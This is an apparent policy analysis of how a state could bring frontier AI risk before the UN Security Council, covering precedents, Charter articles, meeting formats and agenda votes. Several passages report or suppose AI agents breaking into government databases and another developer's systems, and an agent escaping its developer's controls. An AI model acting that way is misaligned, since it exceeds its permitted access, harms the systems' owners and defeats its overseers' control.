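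**COVID-19.** The World Health Organization (WHO) called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020, and Secretary-General António Guterres appealed for a global ceasefire on 23 March. The Security Council did not support his appeal until 1 July, largely because China wanted the resolution to mention the WHO and the United States, then in a dispute with the organisation, did not. In May the United States rejected a compromise that referred to the WHO only indirectly. The resolution that France and Tunisia eventually persuaded the Council to adopt did not name the WHO.

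Hardly anyone on the Council disputed that the pandemic was dangerous, but two permanent members still held up a draft resolution for months over a reference to an organisation. The same two members now host most frontier AI developers. Any draft on AI will contain names that one of them dislikes, perhaps of a company or a model. A small state that needs help quickly would do well to leave such names out, even if it thinks the company deserves to be named.

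In resolution 2532, the Council used the language of the easier Charter test, but the resolution also "demands" that fighting stop. The strength of the Council's verbs therefore does not always match the seriousness of the danger it has found, which gives drafters more room to bargain than the Charter alone would suggest.

### Climate change from 2007 to the 2021 veto

Climate change resembles frontier AI more closely than a virus does. In both cases, some of the harm is in the future, the causes lie in many countries, and some of the states most responsible can veto a resolution.

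The United Kingdom convened the Council's first debate on climate change on 17 April 2007. Papua New Guinea, speaking for Pacific island states, said that the dangers to small islands were no less serious than those facing people threatened by guns and bombs. China replied that the Council lacked the professional competence to deal with climate change. Pakistan, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large group of developing countries, objected that the Council was encroaching on other UN bodies. The debate produced no agreed text.

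Germany got a presidential statement in July 2011, in which the Council expressed concern that climate change might "in the long run" aggravate existing threats to peace. The Council later referred to climate in resolutions about particular places, such as a 2017 resolution on the Lake Chad region. Members seem to have found it easier to agree that drought was worsening a specific conflict than to agree that climate change in general endangered peace.

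In December 2021, Ireland and Niger tried to get the Security Council to make a general statement on climate and security. Their draft would have been the first stand-alone resolution on the subject, according to Security Council Report's *Climate Change and Security* (2021). It asked the Secretary-General to report within two years on climate risks in the countries and regions already on the Council's agenda, according to Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council and Climate Change* (2022). Security Council Report's *S/2021/990* (2021) lists 113 co-sponsors. Twelve members voted for the draft, Russia and India voted against it, and China abstained. The draft failed because Russia's vote was a veto.

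United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk* records the opponents' reasons. Russia argued that instability in each country has its own complicated causes, and that a general approach to climate would distract the Council from them. India said that the Council neither worked by consensus nor reflected the interests of developing countries, and that climate belonged in the UN's climate negotiations. China warned against treating climate as a security issue, though it was willing to consider climate under agenda items about specific countries.

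Niger's ambassador asked why the Council could adopt a resolution on COVID-19 but not on climate change. The reason is probably more political than legal. The COVID-19 text asked for a pause in fighting during an emergency, while the climate draft would have had the Council work on a new subject for years. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that Russia had long opposed such additions to the Council's agenda. It considers the draft's purpose mainly symbolic and the veto predictable.

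Even some supporters had doubts about forcing a vote. According to Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, France feared that a Russian veto would set back the Council's discussions of climate security, and urged Ireland to avoid a showdown. France, Kenya and Vietnam voted for the draft but did not co-sponsor it. Discussion suffered less than France had feared, and in February 2023 Malta convened a Council debate on sea-level rise. But the sponsors did not get their resolution, and Vanuatu and its allies took their legal questions about climate to the International Court of Justice instead.

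A general resolution on "AI and security" would face most of the same objections, this time probably from the United States as well. In 2021 the United States called the climate draft a small, practical step that complemented the work of other bodies. A small state could cite that argument in reply, but doing so is unlikely to change the vote.

### Resolution 1540 and the charge of legislating

Resolution 1540 is the closest the Security Council has come to a general law on dangerous technology. In early 2004, governments were learning how the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had run a network that sold nuclear technology abroad. Existing treaties mostly regulated what states did with weapons of mass destruction and did not fully cover private smugglers and terrorists.

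The Council filled those gaps by acting under Chapter VII. All states must refuse to support non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also pass and enforce laws against such attempts, and control related materials within their territory and at their borders. States report their progress to a Council committee, whose mandate now runs until November 2032.

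The Council had done something similar in resolution 1373, adopted two weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That resolution required every state to act against the financing of terrorism and started the Council's counter-terrorism system, as Global Issues reported on the 25th anniversary of the attacks. In both resolutions, the Council identified a whole class of conduct as a threat and told every government to regulate it, without setting an end date or naming a particular culprit.

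Several governments objected that resolution 1540 was legislation. States normally take on general obligations by negotiating and ratifying treaties, but the resolution bound 191 UN members by the votes of fifteen. India, which was not on the Council, warned that using Chapter VII to legislate could upset the balance between the Council and the General Assembly. Pakistan, a Council member, questioned whether such a small body should make rules for everyone, but voted for the resolution.

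The sponsors answered some of these concerns. They held an open debate before the vote so that other states could comment, and the resolution lets each government choose its own laws and leaves existing treaty obligations intact. They also argued that negotiating a treaty would take too long, which is a fair defence of an emergency measure but less convincing for rules that have now lasted 22 years. The objection was never really settled, but states have mostly complied with resolution 1540, or at least reported that they do, and the Council has renewed the committee's mandate several times.

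Resolution 1540 may already apply to a small part of the AI problem. Its definition of "related materials" includes technology that could help someone design a biological weapon, if a relevant treaty, an international arrangement or a national control list covers it. A government that put an AI model capable of giving such help on its control list could plausibly argue that the resolution required it to keep the model away from terrorists. The resolution would be harder to apply to an AI agent acting on its own, because it defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity" and nobody has decided whether an AI agent can be one.

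A new resolution modelled on resolution 1540 could require every state to stop terrorists from using AI to build weapons of mass destruction. The permanent members spent months negotiating 1540 among themselves because all five wanted to keep these weapons from terrorists. But rules for frontier AI would mostly restrict large American and Chinese companies, and neither government has offered to let the Council write them.

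### Whether frontier AI belongs before the Council

A state can start its case to the Council with harm that crosses borders. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In September, Yoshua Bengio told the Council that loss of control was a danger "none can contain alone", The News International reported in *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Neither incident came close to starting a war, but Article 34 covers situations that might lead to friction, and a foreign company's AI system inside a government database may well qualify.

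A government has a stronger case if it argues that AI spreads knowledge of weapons. France has argued that AI makes expertise in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, and the Council treated the spread of these weapons as a threat to the peace long before modern AI. The government would therefore be asking the Council to accept a new route to a danger it already recognizes. It would still need evidence that a particular system really helps someone who lacks the skills, because a model that only repeats what is in a textbook is not much of a threat.

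Loss of control is the most serious risk on the list and the hardest to fit among the threats the Council usually handles. In September, Guterres named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities as three existential threats. A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings* described a more familiar security problem, in which algorithms interacting with each other "trigger a war". A small state might get further by raising that scenario than by raising human extinction, since preventing accidental wars is clearly the Council's job.

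Guterres chose other examples when he addressed Latvia's debate in November. Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons* lists his three main risks to international peace as military use of AI, disinformation and an "uncontrolled race" driven by commercial interests and geopolitical rivalry. A government cannot assume that everyone who calls AI a threat to peace has the same risks in mind.

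The Security Council can act to prevent harm that has not yet occurred. When it adopted resolution 1540, no terrorist had used a nuclear weapon. Sceptics can still object that the harm from AI is speculative, because the Council usually deals with events that have happened or that everyone can see coming, and scientists disagree about how likely a serious loss of control is. But according to Stanciuc, Bengio reminded the Council that AI companies themselves admit the risks could be catastrophic. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei spoke there of "a risk to humanity as a whole". A day later, President Xi Jinping said that China and the United States had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. These statements make it awkward for a host government to dismiss the risk as science fiction, though they do not establish how likely a catastrophe is.

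There may also be no aggressor, since a loss of control can do harm that nobody intended. This problem is more political than legal, because Article 39 lists threats to the peace separately from acts of aggression, and Ebola had no aggressor either. The Ebola resolution offered help to the affected countries and accused nobody, whereas a complaint about an AI agent implies that a company was careless and that its government allowed it. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) calls for the Council to clarify how AI relates to findings under Article 39, a link it describes as underdeveloped. That would help, but the Council tends to settle such questions one crisis at a time.

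Russia and others would rather leave AI to the General Assembly and specialised bodies. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's September debate, compared with only five statements four years earlier. The Assembly is also the better place for general rules on testing or licensing. But Article 24 gives the Council primary responsibility for peace and security, and Article 11 requires the Assembly to refer a question to the Council when action is necessary. It would be sensible for the Assembly to discuss how to govern AI and for the Council to deal with incidents and weapons. A state could defend a complaint to the Council much more easily if it raised only a specific danger than if it asked the Council to regulate an industry.

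The complaint about unequal representation is harder to answer. Russia's UN mission argued in September that Western countries dominate the Council and would use it to impose a self-serving approach to AI, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. Russia can veto any resolution it dislikes, so a country in Africa or the Pacific could make this complaint with more justice. China's ambassador told the Council that AI should not become a game for "rich countries", dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reported, but China is one of two countries that could block any rule for their own developers.

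A small state without a Council seat can speak in open debates, and elected members can press for its interests, but it has no vote. This is a good reason to be wary of Council legislation on AI, but a much weaker reason to refuse a hearing to a small state that has been harmed, since a refusal would leave it with even less say.

### Three ways to describe the same risk

Suppose a frontier AI agent has escaped its developer's controls and broken into a foreign laboratory's computers, and the same model can give detailed help with making a pathogen. The victim's government could describe this to the Council as a past incident, a type of weapons-related misuse or a possible future catastrophe.

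| Description | Likely to endanger peace? | Threat to the peace? | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An AI agent developed in State X broke into our national laboratory on 3 May, and its developer cannot rule out further attacks." | Yes, if it could cause serious friction or happen again | Only if the harm is grave or continuing | Ebola |
| "Terrorists' use of AI to obtain biological weapons constitutes a threat to international peace and security." | Yes | Yes, with credible evidence that AI gives real help | Resolution 1540 |
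| "Humanity could lose control of advanced AI, with catastrophic consequences." | Arguable, and enough for a discussion | Unlikely to persuade the Council at present | Climate change |

A victim would naturally choose the first description. It gives a date, a place and a government to talk to, so members can check the facts and recommend something practical, such as sharing the agent's activity logs. But the incident may be too small to count as a threat to the peace. If the intrusion ended quickly and nobody died, most members would probably see it as a matter for police or for the two governments. The victim would have a better case if the attacks were continuing, or if they had disrupted hospitals badly enough to cause the kind of instability the Council saw in the Ebola outbreak.

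The second has the best chance of meeting Article 39. It names no company or country, and it relies on a finding about weapons that the Council has repeated for decades. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI for biological weapons and India's concern about terrorists suggest it would find support. But it does not mention the break-in, so a resolution on terrorists could pass unanimously and still leave the victim with no inquiry and no promise from the developer's government.

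If the government's real fear is a global loss of control, the third description is the most honest. France's September briefing showed that this fear can bring ministers and chief executives to the Council. But the fear would be a poor basis for a resolution, because members would disagree about how likely a loss of control is and what the Council could do about it, as they did over climate change.

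A government can describe the risk in more than one way, provided it asks for something different each time. It could report the break-in as a situation likely to endanger peace and ask for an inquiry, then propose a separate draft on AI and biological weapons. If it put both into one draft, a permanent member that objected only to the inquiry would have to veto the weapons rules as well to block it, or could use its objection as an excuse to veto them.

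## Who can call a Council meeting, and in what form

A Security Council member can get the Council to meet about an AI risk by making an informal request. A government outside the Council can write a letter, which formally obliges the Council's president to call a meeting. But many such letters have not led to one, so outside governments usually look for a Council member to back them.

### Five ways in

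The Council's provisional rules of procedure tie most ways of calling a meeting to an article of the Charter. Council members can request a meeting directly under rule 2, without invoking an article.

| Who asks | Charter article | Provisional rule | What the request must concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Council member | None needed | Rule 2 | Any matter for the Council |
| Any UN member | Article 35(1) | Rule 3 | A dispute, or a situation that might lead to friction |
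| A state outside the UN | Article 35(2) | Rule 3 | A dispute to which that state is a party |
| The General Assembly | Article 11(3) | Rule 3 | A situation likely to endanger peace |
| The Secretary-General | Article 99 | Rule 3 | A matter that, in his or her opinion, may threaten peace |

Rule 2 is by far the easiest way to call a meeting. According to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a Council member does not have to publish a letter, and many meetings follow an informal request.

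Everyone else can use Article 35(1), which Security Council Report calls the most common way to bring a dispute or dangerous situation to the Council. The state that writes to the Council does not have to be the victim. A Pacific island government could write about an AI agent that had attacked hospitals in another country, or about one it feared would attack its own.

A state outside the UN has a narrower right under Article 35(2). It can raise only a dispute to which it is a party, and only if it accepts the Charter's obligations to settle that dispute peacefully. A general fear of losing control of AI would not qualify, because there would be no opposing party. The restriction matters little today, since nearly every state belongs to the UN.

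Under Article 11(3), the General Assembly can call the Council's attention to a dangerous situation. A small state would first have to win a vote in the Assembly. That could be worthwhile for a slow-moving danger, but it is a poor way to get help during an attack.

Article 99 has the broadest wording of the four Charter routes. It lets the Secretary-General raise "any matter" without having to identify a dispute or a culprit, so it would suit a case involving a frontier AI system that nobody controlled. Secretaries-General have rarely used it, more for political reasons than because of its wording.

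### When the president does not call a meeting

The Procedure of the UN Security Council explains that during the Council's first decades, members mostly took the word "shall" in rules 2 and 3 literally and treated a meeting as mandatory once requested. They no longer do so for requests from states without a seat on the Council, and numerous written requests from such states have led to no meeting.

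The Council can leave these requests unanswered because the duty to call a meeting comes from its own rules, not from the Charter. It adopted the rules at its first meeting, on 17 January 1946, and still calls them provisional. *The Procedure of the UN Security Council* describes members as implicitly suspending rule 3 when they do not act on a request. A small state could reasonably argue that the word "shall" in the rule makes a meeting mandatory, but nobody can force the Council to meet.

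When the Council does not hold a formally requested meeting, it is usually because the members disagree and none is willing to force a vote, or because they all think a meeting would be unwise at that moment. If the members disagree, a state outside the Council needs to find a member that will insist on a vote, because it cannot vote or call for one itself. It can do little if they all think a meeting would be unwise.

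In September 2025, two countries without a Council seat got public meetings on complaints involving Russia, which has a veto. Poland wrote to the Council after shooting down 19 "drone-type objects" that it said had come from Belarus and Russia. Ten days later, Estonia wrote that three Russian fighter jets had entered its airspace. The Council's five European members (Denmark, France, Greece, Slovenia and the United Kingdom) supported both requests, according to Security Council Report's *Status Update since our September Forecast* (2025). The same five members also requested a meeting of their own on Ukraine that month.

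So a friendly Council member can either support the victim state's letter or make its own request under rule 2. A small state with an AI complaint would do well to arrange both, because its own letter puts its account on record and the member's request is much harder for the president to ignore. Sponsoring a complaint about an American or Chinese company is risky for the member, particularly if it depends on American or Chinese aid, so the small state may have to ask several governments.

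### From letter to meeting

The letter normally goes to the Council's president. In July 2024, when Russia held the presidency, Ukraine instead addressed a request to speak to the "United Nations Security Council". Russia's ambassador called this a violation of standard practice and implied that he had invited Ukraine only because the United States had also asked him to. Sievers and Daws (2024), in *Controversies increase over participation of non-Council Member States in Council meetings*, think the form of address is probably a matter of protocol, not law. Still, a small state has no reason to start an argument about it, so it should probably write to the president even if its complaint is about an American AI company and the president is the American ambassador.

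A useful letter cites Article 35(1), describes what happened and asks for a meeting. It can also propose an agenda item and speakers. Ten Council members did this when they requested a meeting on human rights in North Korea in 2014, according to *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*. A complaint about an AI system might ask for a UN official to brief the Council on the damage and for an independent scientist to explain how the system escaped control.

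The president then consults the other members on whether to meet and when. Political coordinators, the diplomats who manage each delegation's Council business, do most of this work. Their agreement is not binding, and Sievers and Daws (2024) point out in *Two procedural votes on the agenda during March 2024* that a government can support a meeting during these talks and oppose it once the meeting opens.

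UN staff draft a provisional agenda, which the president approves. Members may object to an item's title, because by long practice it should not prejudge the problem. In 2018 they objected to the title "Violation of the borders of the Russian Federation". The Council did not adopt that agenda, but it then met on the same subject under a different title. A small state should therefore avoid a title such as "Attack on our hospitals by Company X". Poland and Estonia got their meetings under an existing item, "Threats to international peace and security", which a state could also use for an AI incident. Using that title does not commit the Council to finding a threat under Article 39.

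When the meeting opens, the members adopt the agenda. If nobody objects, the president announces that it has been adopted. If a member objects, the members hold a procedural vote on it.

The Council also decides who may speak. It invites governments under rule 37, and UN officials and outside experts under rule 39. A state that has brought a matter to the Council under Article 35(1) is eligible for an invitation under rule 37, but the Council only "may" invite it. Under Article 32 of the Charter, the Council "shall" invite a state that is a party to a dispute under consideration, but only if the Council accepts that there is a dispute. A state that wants a right to speak should therefore describe a disagreement with a particular government, for example over that government's refusal to make a company hand over an AI agent's activity logs.

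Council members usually decide informally whether to invite a state to speak, and at times a single objection has been enough to prevent it. In 2018, Turkey could not speak at a meeting on the Palestinian question because one permanent member objected. Votes on invitations are very rare. In July 2023, Russia asked for a vote on whether Ukraine could speak at a meeting on Iran's nuclear programme, and twelve members voted to allow it.

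An outside state that requests a meeting now usually speaks after all fifteen Council members, though it used to speak first. Iran had to wait in July 2024, at a meeting it had requested on the killing of the Hamas leader Ismail Haniyeh in Tehran. Speaking last is a disadvantage because the members have already read out their prepared statements and cannot easily respond. The Council's working methods allow a state with a direct interest to speak first "if appropriate", and Council presidents have let visiting presidents and foreign ministers do so. A small state could therefore improve its chances by sending its foreign minister to New York. The Council accepts video links only in exceptional circumstances. Even Ukraine's president, whose country was under invasion, needed a vote to speak by video in August 2022, which passed 13 to 1 with one abstention.

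The Council can invite a government to answer a complaint but cannot force it to attend. Czechoslovakia refused an invitation in 1948 and South Africa refused one in 1963, both arguing that the Council had no authority over their internal affairs. If an AI developer were based in the United States or China, its government would already be on the Council, but the company's executives could presumably decline to attend.

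### How long it takes

The Council can meet within two days of receiving a letter if the request has enough support. Poland wrote on 10 September 2025, and the Council met on 12 September. Estonia wrote on 20 September, the day after the jets crossed its border, and the Council met on 22 September. The Council met at Iran's request on 31 July 2024, the day of Haniyeh's death.

These intervals come from three successful requests, all concerning military force. Five Council members supported Poland and Estonia, and Iran's request arrived while Russia held the Council presidency. A state with less support and an unfamiliar kind of complaint can expect to wait longer, if it gets a meeting at all.

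An AI incident may also take much longer to investigate. Air defences can track a fighter jet as it crosses a border, but a government whose database has been copied may need weeks to establish that an AI agent did it and which company built the agent. Australia's prime minister spoke publicly in September 2026 about an intrusion that took place in June. A small state could first send a short letter reporting the harm, then name the developer in a later letter if the evidence supports it.

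### Choosing a format

The Council can discuss the same complaint in several kinds of meeting, some of which are closed to the victim. The table relies mainly on Security Council Report.

| Format | Who convenes it | Who can attend | Record | What can result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open meeting | The president, often at a member's request | Council members and invited speakers, with the public watching | Full transcript and webcast | Any Council decision |
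| Private meeting | The president, often at a member's request | Council members and those they invite | A single transcript under restricted access, and a public communiqué | Any Council decision, though members mostly use it for discussion |
| Closed consultations | The president, often at a member's request | Council members and invited UN officials | None | No formal decision, but members can agree on what to do next |
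| "Any other business" | Any Council member, during closed consultations | Council members and invited UN officials | None | The same as closed consultations |
| Informal interactive dialogue | The president, with members' agreement | Council members and the states, organisations or experts they invite | None | An exchange of views |
| Arria-formula meeting | One or more Council members | Whomever the conveners invite | No official record, though conveners webcast some of them | At most a summary by the conveners |

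An open meeting is usually best for a state that wants other governments to hear what happened. It leaves a transcript that the state can quote later, and a host government that objects must do so on camera. But an account of an AI intrusion may reveal weaknesses that the victim has not yet fixed. The state could present those details in a private meeting or an informal interactive dialogue, and give the public a shorter version.

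"Any other business" is the quickest route, because a Council member can raise almost anything there without arranging a separate meeting. But the victim cannot attend, so it has to brief a sympathetic member beforehand and learn from that member afterwards what the others said.

The informal interactive dialogue began as a compromise over format. In February 2009 the African Union and the League of Arab States wanted to talk to the Council about the International Criminal Court's arrest warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir. Some members opposed a formal meeting, so Council members met the two organisations in a conference room. A state could propose the same compromise if members were willing to hear about an AI incident but did not want a public argument with the United States or China.

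Arria-formula meetings are the most open to states without a seat on the Council. Only a Council member can convene one, but states outside the Council can co-sponsor it, as Armenia, Italy and the Netherlands did for the April 2025 meeting on AI, according to Security Council Report. A small state that is worried about loss of control but has not suffered an attack would probably find this the easiest place to start. The effect would be limited, though, because such a meeting does not count as the Council having taken up the matter.

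Once the Council has discussed an item at a formal meeting, the item goes on a list of matters before the Council. If three years pass without another discussion, the Council drops it, unless a UN member asks by the end of February to keep it for another year. A small state could use this rule to keep its complaint on the list, but the complaint appears under its own name only if it has its own agenda item. A meeting under "Threats to international peace and security" is easier to arrange, but a reader of the list could not tell from that title that the Council had discussed AI.

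### What the presidency can and cannot do

A Council member has considerable influence over what the Council discusses during its month as president. The president proposes a programme of work, adds events on subjects it cares about and approves the agenda of each meeting. Latvia used its presidency in November 2026 to raise emerging technology.

A government that wants a planned meeting on frontier AI should therefore approach a future president early. Members generally agree on the programme about two weeks before the month begins, and the president will have chosen the month's main theme long before then. Going by alphabetical order, Portugal should take over from Liberia in January 2027, followed by Russia in February, Trinidad and Tobago in March, the United Kingdom in April and the United States in May. Trinidad and Tobago may be the most promising president for a small state to approach,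 because it also has a small population and will be new to the Council.

The president has limited power over Council meetings. When a member requests a meeting, the president's authority extends only to opening it, according to Sievers and Daws. If another member objects, the Council as a whole decides whether to continue. The programme of work does not bind the Council, and the published version carries a note that "the actual schedule will be determined by developments". In September 2018 members could not agree on a programme because they disagreed about holding a meeting on Nicaragua. The United States, which was president, circulated an unofficial calendar, and the Council still met on Nicaragua the next day.

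The president also cannot decide alone who speaks. In July 2024 Russia, as president, wanted to invite Ukraine to a meeting it had not asked to attend. Another member objected, and the invitation never went out. Presidents do sometimes overstep this limit. In October 2022 Lithuania complained that Gabon, then president, had said Lithuania could speak at a meeting on Ukraine, then reversed the decision at the last minute.

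Rule 20 lets the president decide whether to give up the chair during a question with which his or her country is directly connected. The American ambassador could therefore preside over a meeting about an American AI company. A state that feared this could wait for the presidency to change at the end of the month. If the attack was continuing, it would do better to go ahead, since any Council member can invoke rule 2 whoever is president.

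### The Secretary-General and Article 99

Sources disagree on how often Secretaries-General have used Article 99. JURIST (2024) counts three formal uses before the war in Gaza: over the Congo in 1960, Iran in 1979 and Lebanon in 1989. Just Security's *UN Secretary-General Invokes Article 99 in Letter to Security Council on Gaza* counts six. Sievers and Daws (2026), in *As Secretary-General candidates are encouraged to act under Article 99*, found totals ranging from four to more than a hundred.

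The totals differ because a Secretary-General can follow the wording of Article 99 without citing it, or raise a danger with the Council less formally. In the best-known case, Dag Hammarskjöld's July 1960 letter about the Congo used the article's language but not its number, and he cited the article only when he spoke to the Council that night. On any narrow count, the power has gone unused for decades at a time. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, Kofi Annan and Ban Ki-moon, who held the office from 1992 to 2016, never formally invoked it.

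Annan wrote that he had never found it necessary to invoke Article 99. By his time a Secretary-General could often get a meeting by telephoning the Council's president, though his spokesperson described one such call in 2002 as an exercise of that article. A small state worried about AI could therefore ask the Secretary-General to speak privately to the president, which is much easier politically than a formal letter.

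The Council usually meets soon after a formal letter. It met the same day in 1960 and 1989, and two days later in 1979. But in March 1976, Kurt Waldheim wrote about Lebanon's civil war in an unpublished letter that did not cite Article 99. The Council held no formal meeting on Lebanon for the rest of the year. Arab governments had opposed making the war an international matter. The New York Times suggested that Waldheim had not cited the article because doing so would have obliged the Council to meet.

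António Guterres explicitly cited Article 99 of the UN Charter on 6 December 2023, eight weeks into the war in Gaza. He warned of a catastrophe "with potentially irreversible implications for Palestinians as a whole" and asked for a humanitarian ceasefire. Two days later the Council held two meetings. At the second, the United States vetoed a ceasefire resolution drafted by the United Arab Emirates. Thirteen members voted for the resolution and the United Kingdom abstained.

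The letter probably helped to bring about the vote, since the Emirates had begun drafting earlier but circulated the text to the other members only after the letter arrived. Many governments later praised Guterres in the General Assembly. But the Council had already been meeting regularly on Gaza, so he did not need Article 99 to get its attention. Article 99 might be more useful for an AI danger that the Council was ignoring.

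A Secretary-General also has reasons to hesitate. If nothing comes of the letter, he or she looks powerless, and governments may ask why one crisis deserved a letter and another did not. When Guterres wrote about Gaza, some were uneasy that he had not done the same for Sudan. Any permanent member can also block a Secretary-General's reappointment, so one who wanted a second term would think carefully before writing a letter that accused an American or Chinese company.

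Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, and as of 4 December the Council had not agreed on a successor. DT Next's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears* reports that in the tenth secret straw poll, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, the UN's trade chief, had eleven votes of encouragement and four of discouragement, two of them from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, had eight votes of encouragement and five of discouragement, one of them from a permanent member. Either candidate could therefore face a veto.

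Massoud (2026) points out in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?* that the Charter does not provide for a failure to agree. Some diplomats expect that a current under-secretary-general could act as caretaker. No incoming Secretary-General has been chosen, so governments cannot study that person's statements on AI. At public hearings in April and June, each of the six candidates at the time was asked how they might be more active in the job, including by using Article 99. A small state could ask whoever gets the post, more specifically, whether they would write to the Council about an AI system that its developer could not stop.

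### What a state outside the Council can demand

A small state without a seat can write to the Council about frontier AI risk even if other states object. Under rule 6, the Secretary-General must immediately pass the state's letter to every Council member. The state can also ask for the letter to be published as an official UN document, as Poland's and Estonia's were, so that anyone can read and cite it. If the Council then meets and accepts that the state is a party to a dispute, Article 32 requires the Council to invite it to speak.

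The state can only request everything else, including the meeting itself. Rule 3 seems to entitle it to one, but it cannot rely on getting it. It can also propose a date, a format, an agenda title and a list of experts, but the members can refuse any of them. If they do not let it speak, it can send the Council its statement in a letter, which far fewer people will notice than would have watched the speech. The Dominican Republic sent such a letter in 2021 after the Council left it out of a meeting on Haiti.

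If a state has one committed supporter on the Council, that member can request the meeting in its own name under rule 2, and the president then has to open it. Opponents who want to stop the discussion must object in the chamber, and the state's supporters will then need nine votes to continue.

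## Winning the vote to hold a contested meeting

A Council member that wants to stop a meeting usually objects as soon as the president presents the agenda. If fewer than nine members then vote for the agenda, the president closes the meeting before anyone discusses the subject.

China and Russia have lost most of the agenda votes they have forced since 2005. Objections by the United States have been much more successful, so a small state harmed by an American AI system would have a weaker chance of getting a meeting.

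### Why the veto does not apply

The explanation for treating a discussion as a procedural matter under Article 27(2) of the Charter comes from a June 1945 statement by China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, the four governments that sponsored the UN's founding conference in San Francisco. They were answering a conference subcommittee's written questions about how voting in the Council would work, according to Papers Past's *Voting Procedure*, a newspaper report from that month.

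The four governments accepted that no single member could prevent the Council from discussing a dispute that a state had brought to it. But they wanted a veto over later decisions, such as ordering an investigation, because these might start a chain of events that ended in enforcement. So if an American company's AI agent broke into a foreign ministry, the United States could not stop the Council from discussing the break-in, but it could probably veto an order to investigate the company.

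The San Francisco Statement is not part of the Charter, but the Council has followed it on agenda votes for decades, and members that lose these votes generally accept the result.

### How contested votes have gone

Sievers and Daws, in *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000*, count 19 votes up to August 2025 on adopting an agenda. Four were protests by Russia in March 2024, and every member voted in favour each time. Of the other fifteen proposed meetings, ten went ahead and five did not.

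The table shows selected votes, plus three from 2026. Security Council Report's *The Procedural Vote from 1992 on* lists how each member voted up to February 2025, with the number of the official meeting record. The 2026 counts come from TASS's *Russia, China oppose holding UNSC meeting to discuss Sanctions Committee report*, Al-Ahed News' *Russia, China Reject UN Security Council Meeting on Iran* and ABNA's *Russia and China Reject Efforts to Revive UN Sanctions Mechanism Against Iran*. All three outlets are partisan on Iran, but they agree on the numbers, and Elbalad gives the same count for September.

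| Date | Subject | For | Against | Abstained | Did the meeting go ahead? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2005 | Mass evictions in Zimbabwe | 9 | 5 | 1 | Yes | S/PV.5237 |
| 15 September 2006 | Myanmar | 10 | 4 | 1 | Yes | S/PV.5526 |
| 22 December 2014 | Human rights in North Korea | 11 | 2 | 2 | Yes | S/PV.7353 |
| 9 December 2016 | Human rights in North Korea | 9 | 5 | 1 | Yes | S/PV.7830 |
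| 19 March 2018 | Human rights in Syria | 8 | 4 | 3 | No | S/PV.8209 |
| 26 January 2019 | Venezuela | 9 | 4 | 2 | Yes | S/PV.8452 |
| 31 January 2022 | Russian troops near Ukraine | 10 | 2 | 3 | Yes | S/PV.8960 |
| 25 March 2024 | NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia | 3 | 0 | 12 | No | S/PV.9587 |
| 12 June 2024 | Human rights in North Korea | 12 | 2 | 1 | Yes | S/PV.9653 |
| 12 March 2026 | Sanctions on Iran | 11 | 2 | 2 | Yes | Press reports |
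| July 2026 | Iran's nuclear programme | 11 | 2 | 2 | Yes | Press reports |
| 10 September 2026 | Sanctions on Iran | 11 | 2 | 2 | Yes | Press reports |

The Iran votes of September 2026 show that nine votes are enough to hold a Security Council meeting but not to pass a resolution over a veto. On 10 September, eleven members voted to hold a meeting about the sanctions committee, and China and Russia voted against it but could not stop it. A week later, a draft resolution to extend the committee's panel of experts also received eleven votes, but it failed because the same two members vetoed it, as Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reported. The Council met on Iran's nuclear programme the following month over Russian and Chinese objections, according to Press TV's *China slams US policy on Iran as Russia rejects legality*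 (2026).

Opponents of a meeting on AI would probably borrow arguments from these cases. In January 2022, Russia said the meeting on its troops near Ukraine rested on speculation and called the public format "megaphone diplomacy". The United States replied that it had already held more than 100 private meetings on the crisis, with Russia and with its own partners. A small state could better answer the same charge if it had first asked the developer's government for help and kept a record of the reply.

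### Abstentions can stop a meeting

In March 2018, seven Council members wanted the UN's human rights chief to brief the Council on Syria, but only eight members voted for the agenda, one short of the nine needed. Russia, China, Bolivia and Kazakhstan voted against it, and Côte d'Ivoire, Equatorial Guinea and Ethiopia abstained. If any of the three abstainers had voted in favour, the meeting would have gone ahead despite the objections of two permanent members.

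Russia's proposal for a meeting on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia failed by an even wider margin. Nobody voted against it, but twelve members abstained. Russia tried again three days later under a different agenda title and got six votes, still too few. Countries friendly to the United States could also abstain to block a meeting on a complaint about an American AI company, without voting against the victim.

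Procedural votes are often close. The Council held twelve between 2014 and February 2020, on agendas, speakers and other matters. Six proposals failed, and four passed with exactly nine votes, according to Security Council Report's *Procedural Vote*.

The safest approach is to get nine members to sign the request for the meeting. Sievers and Daws describe five contested meetings that nine or more members had requested, four on North Korea and one on Myanmar, and all five went ahead. The Syria request had only seven signatures, and its vote was the only one of the 32 procedural votes they studied whose result was hard to predict, so governments evidently count votes well before the meeting.

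Fewer signatures can be enough. The United States alone asked for the January 2022 meeting on Ukraine, and four members asked for the June 2024 meeting on North Korea. But a small state lacks the United States' means of winning the remaining votes.

If the vote fails, the supporters can still hold an informal meeting. After the Syria vote, the human rights chief gave his briefing at an Arria-formula meeting that members arranged immediately. Procedural votes take place only at formal meetings, so opponents could not use one to stop it.

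### When the United States objects

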